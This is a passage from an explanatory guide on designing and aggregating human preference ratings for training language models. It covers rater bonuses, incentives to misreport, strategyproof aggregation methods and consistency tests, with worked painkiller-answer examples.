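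In further experiments, the exact pass mark mattered little, but the bonus had to be large enough for people to care about. Ho and colleagues point out that Shaw, Horton and Chen, who compared 14 ways of motivating workers, offered bonuses of only 3 cents on a base of 30 cents, which may be why most made little difference. Bonuses also improved work only on tasks where people who spent longer did better. A developer can check for this in a pilot before offering bonuses. Rereading an answer about painkillers may well help a pharmacist find another error, but it probably won't help someone who has never heard of the drug interaction.

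The closest evidence on AI outputs is mixed. When Jain and colleagues repeated their fact-checking experiment with a bonus for accuracy, overall accuracy didn't rise. Among workers without AI help, accuracy on the sentences the AI had misjudged was 67.1% with the bonus and 61.4% without it (p = 0.049). Those sentences were harder, so extra effort could plausibly help, but a result this close to the usual 0.05 cutoff needs to be replicated. The bonus also didn't stop workers with AI help from relying on it too much.

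### When checks cover only part of the form

The developer can write check questions with known answers about whether a painkiller answer is correct, and sometimes about which response is better. Check questions about relevance, or about how well an answer explains the risks, are much harder to write. If the developer pays a bonus only for accurate correctness ratings, the rater has a reason to look hard for factual errors and quickly give a 5 on everything else.

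Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, describe this problem with the example of teachers. Because pay influences what people focus on as well as how hard they work, teachers paid according to test scores may work harder on the basic skills that the tests measure and neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking.

In their model, when the developer can measure one part of the job perfectly and another part not at all, the best bonus rate for the measured part is

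B₁ − B₂d

B₁ is the value to the developer of a little more effort on the measured part, B₂ is the same for the unmeasured part, and d is the effort lost from the unmeasured part for each unit added to the measured part. Suppose an extra minute on correctness is worth 10 cents, an extra minute on risks is worth 8 cents, and each minute added to correctness takes half a minute from risks. The best bonus is then 10 − 8 × 0.5 = 6 cents per minute of careful work, less than the 10 cents that correctness would justify on its own. If reading for errors also helps the rater judge the risks, d is negative and the best bonus rises above 10 cents.

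In the extreme case, where raters find a minute of work equally burdensome whichever part of the task they spend it on, any bonus for correctness pulls all of their attention away from the risks. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the neglected part is essential, a fixed wage with no bonus is best, even for workers who don't mind uncertain pay. The proof assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. Conscientious raters may do so, but the result is less reassuring for a project whose raters skim by default.

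A developer who chooses flat pay to avoid distorting the answers should pay by the hour rather than by the item. A flat fee per item is a piece rate, which rewards the number of ratings regardless of their quality, so a rater who rushes earns more per hour.

Adding instructed checks to every part of the form doesn't solve the problem. Raters in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) judged whether German TikTok comments referred to immigrants and whether they portrayed them negatively. The checks told raters what to select for both questions. One rater passed but barely agreed with the others about negative portrayals, with an average kappa of 0.13. That rater may have been careless about the harder question or may have sincerely seen the comments differently, and a check that only tests whether someone follows instructions can't distinguish the two. The researchers excluded that rater,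 as well as someone who got two of three checks right, because the pass mark was 80%. With three checks, a careful rater who has a 5% chance of missing each one would fail 14% of the time.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest a better remedy, which is to divide the work so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure, with stronger incentives, and another does the rest. The painkiller form already splits this way. A pharmacist can score correctness as a separate task, with a small payment for each planted error found and a deduction for each false alarm. Other raters, paid by the hour, can choose the better answer for the patient, while the developer uses check questions and repeated items to decide whose work needs a closer look. Some of the pharmacist's checks should be answers that omit a vital warning. If every planted error is a false statement, the pharmacist will learn to stop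 looking for omissions.

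## When raters want to steer the model

Paying raters by the hour removes most of the financial reasons to misreport, but some raters also care how the finished model will behave. A rater who thinks AI systems shouldn't give medical advice might always mark the vaguer of two answers about painkillers as better for the patient, even after finding the other more useful. This rater can still pass every check question. The developer's main defense is the rule it uses to combine raters' answers.

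### Pulling an average towards an extreme

Suppose five raters rate from 0 to 1 how strongly a model should warn patients about side effects. Their honest answers are 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and the developer trains the model to match the mean, 0.50. The fifth rater wants stronger warnings and can raise the mean to 0.52 by reporting 1.0 instead of 0.9. The fourth rater has more room to exaggerate. Reporting 1.0 instead of 0.6 would raise the mean from 0.50 to 0.58, close to the 0.6 that rater wants.

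Raters who want fewer warnings can do the same in the other direction. If each rater gives the report that best serves their aim given everyone else's reports, the reports end up at 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1. The mean is still 0.50 because the exaggerations happen to cancel out here, but the developer now sees two opposed groups when the raters' actual opinions were spread fairly evenly.

The median, or middle report, is also 0.5, and it stays there when the fifth rater switches to 1.0. That rater can move it only by reporting less than 0.5, which lowers it when the rater wants it higher. According to *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019), Moulin proved that the median is strategyproof, meaning that no rater can gain by misreporting a preference, whenever preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked when each person has an ideal value and likes the result less the further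 it moves from that value in either direction.

Raters need to see that an extreme answer moves the median no further than a moderate one on the same side, and to trust that the developer really uses the median, but they don't need to understand the proof. The protection also depends on what raters want. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) considers raters who want the developer to pick their own answer as the median. These raters do best by reporting their guess of where the median will be.

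### More scores, more room to exaggerate

In the earlier painkiller example, a rater scored two answers from 1 to 7 on three criteria, and with equal weights answer A led B by a third of a point. If that rater wanted to make sure A won, they could give A three 7s and B three 1s. A's lead would then be 6 points, enough to cancel out 18 honest raters who each preferred B by a third of a point. On a form that asks only which answer is better, the rater would cast one vote for A whether or not they exaggerated.

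Raters can still manipulate the result when the developer pools comparisons of several outputs. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that standard RLHF implicitly uses a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each output by how often it beats the others. Suppose three raters rank A over B over C, and two rank B over A over C. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and all of those with C, for an average of 80%, while B averages 70%. If B's two supporters falsely choose C over A, A's average drops to 60% and B comes first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes raters who understand the aggregation rule as strategic agents.

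Taking the median of each score separately stops the 7s and 1s from dragging the result. But this works only if raters care about each quality independently and the developer can change one quality without affecting the others. When qualities compete, the protection can fail. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, give an example with three public projects. Here are their numbers, recast as five raters dividing 100 points of importance among three qualities of an AI answer:

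| | Brevity | Tone | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Rater 2 | 10 | 65 | 25 |
| Rater 3 | 10 | 8 | 82 |
| Rater 4 | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| Rater 5 | 5 | 10 | 85 |
| Median | 10 | 10 | 60 |

The medians add up to 80, so the developer scales them up to 12.5, 12.5 and 75. Rater 1 thinks that puts too much weight on safety. If rater 1 reports 35, 35 and 30 instead, the medians become 10, 10 and 30. The developer doubles these to 20, 20 and 60, which are the weights rater 1 wanted.

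An alternative is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the raters' answers. Unlike separate medians, it always stays within the range of combinations the raters asked for. However, *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) finds that it gives weaker protection against misreporting.

### How much damage one rater can do

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study what strategic raters can do to RLHF. In their model, each rater compares a fixed set of outputs, and a rater's reward for an output is a weighted sum of its features, such as brevity or the number of warnings. A rater who lies picks a false set of weights and answers every comparison as if those weights were real. A training method is strategyproof if, for every rater i,

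Uᵢ(truthful answers, others' answers) ≥ Uᵢ(false answers, others' answers)

Uᵢ is the trained model's average value to rater i, judged by that rater's real preferences. The condition must hold for every possible lie, whatever the other raters submit.

If a developer chooses between models by adding up raters' rewards, a rater can change the result by lying, even when there are only two raters. Suppose one cares only about brevity and the other only about warnings. Model A scores 0.5 on both qualities, while model B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warnings. With honest raters, A wins by 1 to 0.75. But if the first rater pretends to dislike warnings as much as they like brevity, A's apparent value to that rater falls from 0.5 to 0. B then wins by 0.75 to 0.5, and the first rater gets the briefer model.

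Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad, using a case like this one. Suppose four raters want accuracy, each with a weight of 0.25, so a very accurate model is worth about 1 to them in total. A second model is inaccurate but full of elaborate formatting, which nobody wants, and has a trace of something the fifth rater likes. The fifth rater pretends to care about formatting with a weight of 1. If the second model has slightly more formatting than the first has accuracy, it wins, and the four raters lose the accuracy they wanted for almost no gain to the fifth.

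A rater can exaggerate this way even if the form asks only for choices, by choosing more consistently. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a rater with a weight of 0.25 on a feature picks the output with one more unit of that feature 56% of the time, and a rater with a weight of 1 picks it 73% of the time.

This is a worst case in which one rater can claim a preference as strong as everyone else's combined. The proof also concerns a research method that, unlike ordinary RLHF, estimates each rater's rewards separately and adds them up.

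Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any fully strategyproof method with k raters will, in the worst case, produce a model with at most 1/k of the total benefit of the best one. That limit is 20% with five raters and 2.5% with 40, which is about how many raters OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Collecting more answers from each rater doesn't raise the limit.

The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. If there are at least three possible outcomes and voters may have any preferences, a strategyproof voting rule without randomness must either always pick one particular voter's favorite or always choose from the same two options. In the first case, suppose there are k voters and the favored voter's top choice is worthless to everyone else, while their second choice is nearly as good for them and is everyone else's favorite. The rule picks the top choice, for a total benefit of 1 when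 nearly k was available. In the second case, both options may be worthless to everyone. Adding randomness doesn't avoid the problem.

### Taking the median of raters' preferences

The median escapes the theorem by limiting which preferences people can have. Kleine Buening and colleagues adapt this idea to RLHF in an algorithm called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate, the set of weights that makes a rater's choices as probable as possible. It has five steps:

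1. Estimate each rater's weights separately from that rater's choices.
2. Around each estimate, mark out a confidence set containing all the weights that are still plausible given the data.
3. Take one plausible set of weights from each rater and find the median weight for each feature. Repeat this for all combinations to get a set of plausible medians.
4. Score each possible model by the plausible median that makes it look worst.
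5. Train the model with the best of these worst-case scores.

Suppose the five raters' estimated weights on warnings are 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, each of which could be off by 0.1 in either direction. The true median could then be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The algorithm uses a weight of 0.4 to reward a model for adding warnings and 0.6 to penalize it for removing them.

The guarantee requires that rewards be weighted sums of a known list of features and that the developer can produce every combination of those features within their limits. The best model then has as much as possible of every feature with a positive median weight and as little as possible of every feature with a negative one, so only the sign of each median matters. A rater who agrees with the sign gains nothing by lying, and one who disagrees can't flip it because their honest answer already counts on the other side. Real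 answers don't allow every combination of features, since a very short answer can't include every warning.

If the developer knew exactly how much weight each rater puts on each feature, raters would always do best by answering honestly. When the developer has to estimate those weights, a rater can gain by lying, but the upper bound on that gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per rater, so four times as many comparisons halve it. Each rater's comparisons must also vary enough to reveal their weight on every feature, because a lie could push training towards any model, not just the best one.

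The other guarantee is that the trained model approaches the best one as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. The proof assumes that the median weight gets close to the mean as raters are added, but this is false if opinions are lopsided. Suppose 60 raters find warnings slightly annoying, with a weight of −0.1, and 40 depend on them because they take other medicines, with a weight of 0.9. The mean is 0.3, so warnings do more good than harm overall. But the median is −0.1, so the algorithm would remove the warnings. Adding more raters in the same proportions would not bring the median closer to the mean.

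No ordinary rater could check any of this. They would have to take the developer's word that lying gains them little.

### Charging groups for their influence

Another approach lets people exaggerate but charges them for the effect. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) imagine several hospitals or company departments sharing one fine-tuned model. Each group reports its size and a reward model of its preferences, and the provider trains for the highest total value, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Without a charge, a group that values every output at least a little, but some more than others, can always gain by understating how much it values its least favorite.

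The remedy extends the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment from auction theory. Each group pays the difference between what the others would get from a model trained without that group and what they get from the actual model. Suppose a hospital values a thorough model at $10,000 and a brief one at $2,000, while the other hospitals together value the thorough model at $4,000 and the brief one at $9,000. Ignoring the penalty, the thorough model is chosen because its total value is $14,000, compared with $11,000 for the brief one. Without this hospital, the others would have had the brief model, so it pays the $5,000 they lost. The thorough model is still worth $5,000 to it after the payment.

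If the hospital actually valued the thorough model at only $6,000, reporting that honestly would get it the brief model, which is worth $2,000 to it, at no charge. Exaggerating the value to $10,000 would get it the thorough model, but after paying $5,000 it would gain only $1,000.

Computing these bills exactly takes an extra training run for each group. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. One uses checkpoints saved during the main run in place of the missing models, which requires no extra training but loses the strict guarantee of honesty. The other stops the extra runs early, which keeps the guarantee but can produce negative bills, so the provider may have to pay a group. In tests with Llama 2 and two simulated groups, one favoring harmlessness and the other humor, groups gained by exaggerating when they weren't billed, but did best by being honest when they were.

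A hospital has to put a money value on its preferences, understand that its bill depends on the cost to the others, and trust the provider's account of a model that nobody will ever use. This could work for paying customers, but not for hired raters, who expect the developer to pay them.

### Giving accurate raters more weight

Hao and Duan use influence itself as the reward. Each rater states the probability that one output is better, the developer later learns which one really was, and each rater's weight changes by this rule:

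new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

Every rater's weight falls, but the weights of accurate raters fall more slowly. With five raters and 100 rounds, the recommended α is about 0.12. A rater who always says 90% and is right 90% of the time has an average squared error of 0.09, compared with 0.24 for one who always says 60% and is right 60% of the time. After 100 rounds, the first rater has about six times the weight of the second.

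Scoring raters by squared error, as in the quadratic scoring rule, rewards them for reporting their true beliefs. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan (2026) show how a cruder rule can reward exaggeration. The rule gives a rater a weight of 1 for an error of up to 0.2, 0.5 for a larger error of up to 0.5, and 0 for anything above that. A rater who believes an outcome is 60% likely can expect a weight of 0.3 by reporting 60%, but 0.6 by reporting 80%.

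They also prove that the weighted average eventually does nearly as well as the best single rater. For five raters and 100 rounds, however, their formula guarantees only that the extra squared error is at most about 0.27 per round, which is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Lowering the limit to 0.027 would take 10,000 rounds, or about 190 years at one update a week. Actual results may be much better than the limit, and in a test with simulated raters, the weights reflected accuracy within 100 rounds.

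The bigger obstacle is that someone must find out the right answer. Hao and Duan consider traffic reports that road sensors can later confirm, and say that ordinary crowdsourcing lacks this kind of check. A panel of pharmacists could check whether an answer about painkillers is correct. To check a preference, the developer could use customers' later choices, but raters would then be predicting what customers like instead of reporting their own preferences.

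Raters would have to trust the developer's later verdicts and understand, or accept, that reporting honest probabilities earns them the most weight. The proof also assumes that raters want only weight. A rater who cares about one issue could forecast honestly for a year to accumulate weight, then lie about that issue.

### What people do when they know an algorithm is learning from them

None of this research observed paid raters trying to steer a language model. The closest evidence comes from *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), in which 213 people played the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the other player rejects it, both get nothing. People who were told their choices would train an AI rejected more offers of $1 to $3 than people who weren't (p = 0.01). The same effect appeared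 in a second experiment, even when participants would never encounter the AI they trained.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman et al., 2024) reports five studies in which people changed their behavior to teach an AI. Participants received only 5% of their winnings from one of 24 rounds, so rejecting $3 cost them less than a cent on average. Raters who are paid the same whatever they choose wouldn't have to give up even that much to steer a model. The participants may have been showing the AI how people ought to behave instead of how they usually do, which isn't necessarily deceptive, and some developers would prefer that answer.

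Users of recommendation systems also try to steer the algorithm. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) gave 750 people a custom music player. People told that the algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those told it relied on listening time. Nearly half of the participants said they adapt their behavior on the platforms they normally use, and some ignore content they enjoy to avoid getting too much of it. But these people were shaping their own recommendations, so they had a stronger motive than a rater training a model for strangers.

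Puppe and Rollmann tested whether people find the best lie. They had 120 people vote in groups of five on how to divide a budget among three projects, and paid each person more the closer the result came to that person's assigned ideal. Under the mean, people voted for extremes when they could easily see that this would help. Under the scaled median, more votes were truthful, and nobody in rater 1's position found the winning lie, even when they could see everyone else's ideal. The rule's complexity seems to have protected it, though that protection may not last on a long project.

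The mathematical results therefore show what strategic raters could do, but they don't measure how common such raters are. To look for steering, a developer can randomly split raters into two groups and truthfully tell one that its ratings will train the model and the other that its ratings will only measure it. If the two groups rate the same painkiller answers differently, some raters are probably trying to steer the model.

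## Testing whether the answers reflect stable preferences

Unlike a rater who wants to steer the model, a rater with no definite preference may choose one of the painkiller answers only because they were asked to. A "can't tell" option identifies some of these cases, but people often give an opinion to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The developer can learn more by asking again after a delay, with new wording, or with the answers in a different order. A settled preference should stay the same under these changes and be consistent with what the rater says about related items.

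### Repeating an item

The developer should first show the rater an item they have already judged, with nothing changed. A different answer suggests that the rater has no settled view or wasn't paying attention. In that case, a change in the answer after rewording would be weak evidence that the wording mattered.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of this kind. People compared pairs of AI answers to their own past questions, and one answer in each pair drew on personal information. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of cases. The rate was 74% (34 of 46) when they had first called that answer "much better" and 59% (17 of 29) when they had called it "slightly better". They could also answer "about the same", so not every changed answer was a reversal. The gap between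 strong and slight preferences could be chance in a sample this small, but it supports recording the two separately in entry 1.

Some judgments are more stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people scored how similar two AI answers were on a five-point scale. When they rescored pairs after a long delay, every new score was within one point of the old one. That standard is lenient, since two random scores would meet it about half the time, but meeting it every time is still impressive. People may find it easier to notice a similarity than to decide which answer they prefer.

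Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. That is enough to spot someone who answers at random but not to rank careful raters. With 20 repeats, a rater who is consistent 80% of the time could easily score anywhere from 62% to 98%.

### Changing the wording, the order and the question

If raters answer consistently when the same question is repeated, the developer can reword the question without changing its meaning. "Is this response helpful?" could become "Does this response assist the user effectively?", but "Is it accurate?" can't become "Is it accurate and complete?", because that adds a criterion. A rater whose answer changes with the wording may be forming a preference on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind, which psychologists call a constructed preference. The two wordings may also mean different things to the rater, so several people should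 confirm that the wordings have the same meaning.

Each rater should see the two wordings on different days. Giving each wording to different raters requires no extra ratings, but it shows only the average effect. If half the raters move towards answer A and the other half towards B, the average won't change.

Next, the developer swaps the positions of the two answers. A rater who always picks the first one listed will be consistent on plain repeats but will change answers whenever the order is reversed. Most cases are less obvious. Suppose a rater judges carefully 70% of the time, at random each time an item appears, and otherwise takes the first-listed answer. If careful choices never change and favor each position equally, this rater's choices will match on 79% of plain repeats and 70% of reversed ones. That gap is too small to detect reliably in one person's 20 repeats, so the developer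 should pool results from many raters.

Failure on reversed items suggests that the rater made little effort, or that the answers were so long that the rater had forgotten one by the end of the other. Order also affects attentive people somewhat. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) presented responses one after the other and found that people scored the second about 2.6 points higher on a 100-point scale.

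Finally, the developer can compare a rater's answers to related questions. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people talked with four AI models side by side, then ranked the models and scored each from 0 to 100. The model with the highest score was also ranked first 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. Since people gave both answers in the same session, forgetting can't explain much of the mismatch. Yet 92% of the same people agreed that a description of ideal AI behavior they had written two years earlier still reflected their preferences. People may well have stable principles and still be unsure which of four conversations they liked best, although the 92% may overstate that stability because it is easy to agree with your own old statement.

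Inconsistent answers to related questions can mean that the rater has no coherent view, that the questions measure different things, or that the payment rule gives the rater a reason to make one answer depend on another.

### Consistent raters who mean different things

None of the four tests detects when raters interpret a question differently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative, another reassuring, and a third practical, each can still give the same answer after a week, under a new wording and in either order, because each is applying a stable standard. They disagree because they are answering different questions, but the disagreement looks like a difference in values. A rater who plans to steer the model can also pass by following that plan consistently.

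To find out whether raters interpret a question differently, the developer has to compare them with each other or talk to them. Differential item functioning is a statistical method for finding items on which groups differ even though their members otherwise answer alike. Suppose nurses and pharmacists score most painkiller answers the same way, but nurses rate short, reassuring answers as much more helpful. The two groups may interpret "helpful" differently, or nurses may value reassurance more. Asking a few people from each group to explain their scores should help show which explanation is right. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest 10 to 20 interviews.

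### Inconsistency in two public datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many ratings used in RLHF aren't preferences, and they searched two datasets for evidence. One is PRISM, in which 1,500 people held live conversations with AI models and scored the answers on a slider from 1 to 100 (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). The other is PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100.

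Neither dataset was designed as a retest, so the researchers looked for near-duplicates scored by the same person, using software that measures similarity of meaning. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, where 1 is the maximum. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
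| Pairs that differed by at least 15 points | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Inconsistency rate of the median rater | 56.4% | 36.7% |

In 44 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, the prompt, the answer and the model were all identical. The researchers read these cases and sorted them into four groups:

| Classification | Cases | Example and scores |
|---|---|---|
| No real attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
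| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement error | 4 | An answer that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | An answer agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 |

The counts are much weaker evidence than they seem, though the examples are striking. The median rate of 56.4% for PRISM is the least convincing. It appears to come from a larger set of pairs, since a robustness check in the same paper includes 43,933 PRISM pairs above the 0.9 cutoff, 55% of them classed as inconsistent. PRISM participants saw up to four models' answers to each opening question, which gives 42,306 pairs of answers to compare. These totals are so close that the robustness check probably counted pairs of different answers to the same question. If so, much of the "inconsistency" is just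 people scoring a good answer above a bad one.

The figure of 136 has a similar problem. Only 65 of those pairs had identical answers, so in the other 71 the rater may have had a reason to give different scores.

Even the 44 exact repeats may not test stability over time. After the opening turn, PRISM showed participants two answers from the same model, which could be identical. One of the 44 is a reply to a user's thanks for investment advice. A participant is unlikely to have received that reply on two separate occasions, so the duplicates were probably on the same screen.

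The 44 cases also can't show how often people fail, because the researchers selected them for having scores at least 15 points apart. Kirk and colleagues had earlier examined a different set of 44 cases in which the same participant scored identical answers, usually from two related models. Those scores differed by a median of 1 point and an average of 5.8. Most of these answers also appeared together, so this isn't a retest either, but it shows that people usually give duplicates similar scores.

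The classification depends on the researchers' own judgment. They labeled a case "no real attitude" largely because they couldn't imagine a plausible preference about its content. They report that all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, belong in that group. This follows almost directly from how they sorted the cases, so it isn't independent support for the categories.

In PluriHarms, all 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts. In four of those pairs, the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful than the other. Their breakdown implies that about 106 of the 240 differences were in the direction they expected. Someone who scores a request for graphic animal abuse well above a milder request isn't being inconsistent.

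The three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent are a better test. In 16.7% of observations on these pairs, the scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 and 0 to two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which is hard to defend. But a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the average scores for the two reactor prompts were 15 points apart. One mentions ignoring alarms and the other maximizing power output, so raters may have seen a real difference.

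Inattention could explain many of the remaining cases. A bored rater might well score the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 on a slider. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, and that it varies with content and wording. However, people can pass an obvious check and skim everything else, and they may skim technical prompts more than simple ones. To test whether inattention is to blame, a developer could offer a random half of raters a bonus for accuracy on hidden check questions, then compare how consistently the two halves answer repeated questions that carry no bonus. If the bonus makes raters more consistent, low effort was part of the problem. Paying for consistency would spoil the test by giving raters a reason to memorize their answers.

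### What removing inconsistent raters changed

The finding with the largest practical consequences is that removing the most inconsistent PluriHarms raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers didn't identify these raters by failed repeats. They grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme:

inconsistency = variance of the scores within the theme ÷ variance expected in a random group of that rater's scores

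Variance measures how spread out the scores are. A low ratio means that the rater gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme, which isn't always good. Suppose a theme covers medicines. One rater gives every prompt a score of about 90. Another gives 5 to a question about a safe dose and 95 to a request for help poisoning someone. The second rater is more discerning, but counts as more inconsistent under the formula if the two raters' scores across all themes are about equally spread out.

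The half of raters with lower ratios gave harm scores that were 13.2 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards permissive verdicts. Another possible explanation is that people who condemn everything on a dangerous theme get both low ratios and high average scores. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points, half the gap between the two groups.

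The researchers got verdicts by simulating panels of five raters and counting a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above the midpoint. An appendix reports 17 flipped prompts when the panels came from the more consistent half and 11 when they came from the less consistent half, but doesn't explain how these counts produce 18.6%. Removing any half of the raters would flip some verdicts, because raters are closely split on some prompts. A comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how many.

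Nothing here shows that the new verdicts are better, and the researchers say it's an open question whether filtering improves reward models. A developer should therefore report results with and without the raters it removes, and shouldn't remove anyone only because their scores vary.

### Agreement, chance and truth

As with the physicians' correctness ratings, two raters can often agree by luck when one answer is very common. Like kappa, a measure called Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

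alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

In one task from *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), raters decided whether texts contained negative campaigning. They agreed 98.7% of the time, but alpha was 0.869. Based on these figures, chance alone would have produced about 90% agreement, probably because few of the texts were negative. Alpha was below 0.4 for half of the study's 14 tasks. Alpha can also be calculated so that a near miss counts as a smaller disagreement than an opposite answer, and it works when each rater has judged only some of the items.

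How ties are counted affects agreement rates as well as win rates. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), pairs of human raters comparing research proposals gave the same answer only 44% of the time, but they picked opposite winners only 10% of the time. In the remaining 46%, one rater called a tie and the other picked a winner.

Another mistake is to calculate agreement from the position of the chosen answer. If one rater sees A first and another sees B first, they will choose different positions when both prefer A. Broukhim and colleagues report an alpha near zero for the choices in their study and attribute it to this effect.

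Raters can agree closely and still be wrong. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected preferences about advertisements in AI answers, repeatedly split the ratings into random halves and compared the results. The halves scored about 0.97 for agreement, where 1 is a perfect match. The average preference was therefore very stable, but both halves would contain any mistake that most raters shared. Similarly, *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) found that an AI model repeated its own judgments of research papers more reliably than people did, but warns that this doesn't make the model more accurate.

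### How many raters each item needs

Adding raters cancels out individual errors. Suppose that differences between items account for 40% of the variation in scores and individual error accounts for the other 60%. One rater's reliability is then 0.4. Averaging five independent raters cuts the error part to a fifth, from 0.60 to 0.12, so reliability rises to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.12), or 0.77. For k raters who each have reliability r, the formula is

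reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Broukhim and colleagues used this approach to estimate how many raters are needed to collect preference data. They took 100 pairs of AI responses from PRISM and recruited 106 people, half to read the responses and half to hear them in a synthetic voice. Each person scored 20 pairs on a hidden 100-point scale. After exclusions, each response had about nine ratings in each format. The table applies the formula to their single-rater figures and to the example above.

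| Raters per response | Text | Audio | One rater at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| 9 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

By the researchers' standard, one rater gives poor reliability, three or four give moderate reliability, and about nine give good reliability for audio and nearly good reliability for text. The difference between text and audio could be due to chance (p = 0.094 for a single rater). These figures are for scores given to separate responses. Choices between two answers to the same question may be less reliable, because those answers are often closer in quality than answers to different questions.

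Readers and listeners preferred the same response in only 53 of the 100 pairs. Some of the disagreement is noise, since two panels of readers would also disagree on close pairs. But readers also gave more credit for length, and listeners named a winner at smaller differences in score, so a developer building a voice assistant shouldn't assume that preferences about written answers will carry over.

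Adding raters won't make the results reliable if people aren't trying. In a follow-up where people also heard the conversation leading up to the responses, one group's single-rater reliability was 0.03. With nine such raters, reliability would reach only about 0.2. The researchers traced the low reliability to people who barely distinguished between responses. The formula used to project reliability for more raters also counts a shared bias as real differences between items.

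A developer can save money by using more raters only where opinions are likely to differ. When GPT-4o's scores for two responses were far apart, a single person's scores gave the same winner as the full panel's 76–78% of the time. When GPT-4o's scores were close, the figure was 49–52%. Broukhim and colleagues suggest two raters for the clear pairs and three for the rest. However, people and the AI model may share a mistake, which can make a pair look clear and get fewer raters. Check questions chosen by a reward model carry a similar risk.

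### What published studies leave out

Readers of a study often can't tell whether its ratings would pass any of these tests. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked 284 papers from major language-technology conferences against 20 items that a study could report about its human evaluation. Half of the papers reported seven items or fewer, and none reported all 20. Even a brief mention counted as reporting an item.

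| Information | Share of papers that reported it |
|---|---|
| Qualities that raters judged | 98% |
| Number of items rated | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Instructions to raters | About 50% |
| Agreement between raters | 46% |
| Payment | 29% |
| Procedures to ensure quality | 22% |
| Statistical measures of uncertainty | 9% |
| Calculation of the sample size needed | 0% |

Papers that reported the number of raters used a median of three. If those raters were about as reliable as the readers in the audio study, their average score would have a reliability of only 0.49.

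Careful researchers can also make mistakes when reporting agreement figures. Mei and colleagues offer a model paragraph for other researchers to follow, in which they report that their own raters agreed on 73% of yes-or-no questions, but they give the figure as 81% in their methods section.

A developer who wants others to be able to judge its ratings should report at least:

1. The exact question and answer options, the instructions, and how the order of the outputs varied.
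2. Who the raters were, how they were recruited and paid, and what they knew about any bonus.
3. The number of items, the number of raters per item, and the reason for both.
4. Any check questions and exclusions, with results before and after the exclusions.
5. Agreement between raters, including the formula, the treatment of ties and the margin of error.
6. Consistency on repeated, reworded and reversed items, with the delay between showings.
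7. How the developer combined the answers, including any weights.

### From a pattern to its cause

Low effort can produce almost any kind of inconsistency, so the developer should rule it out before concluding that raters have no settled view. Even then, most patterns have more than one possible cause, so the next test should change one thing for a randomly chosen half of the raters or items and leave the other half unchanged.

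| What the developer sees | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Raters are consistent on short answers but not on long ones or on the last entries of a form | Overload | Shorten or divide half of the long items and see whether repeats improve |
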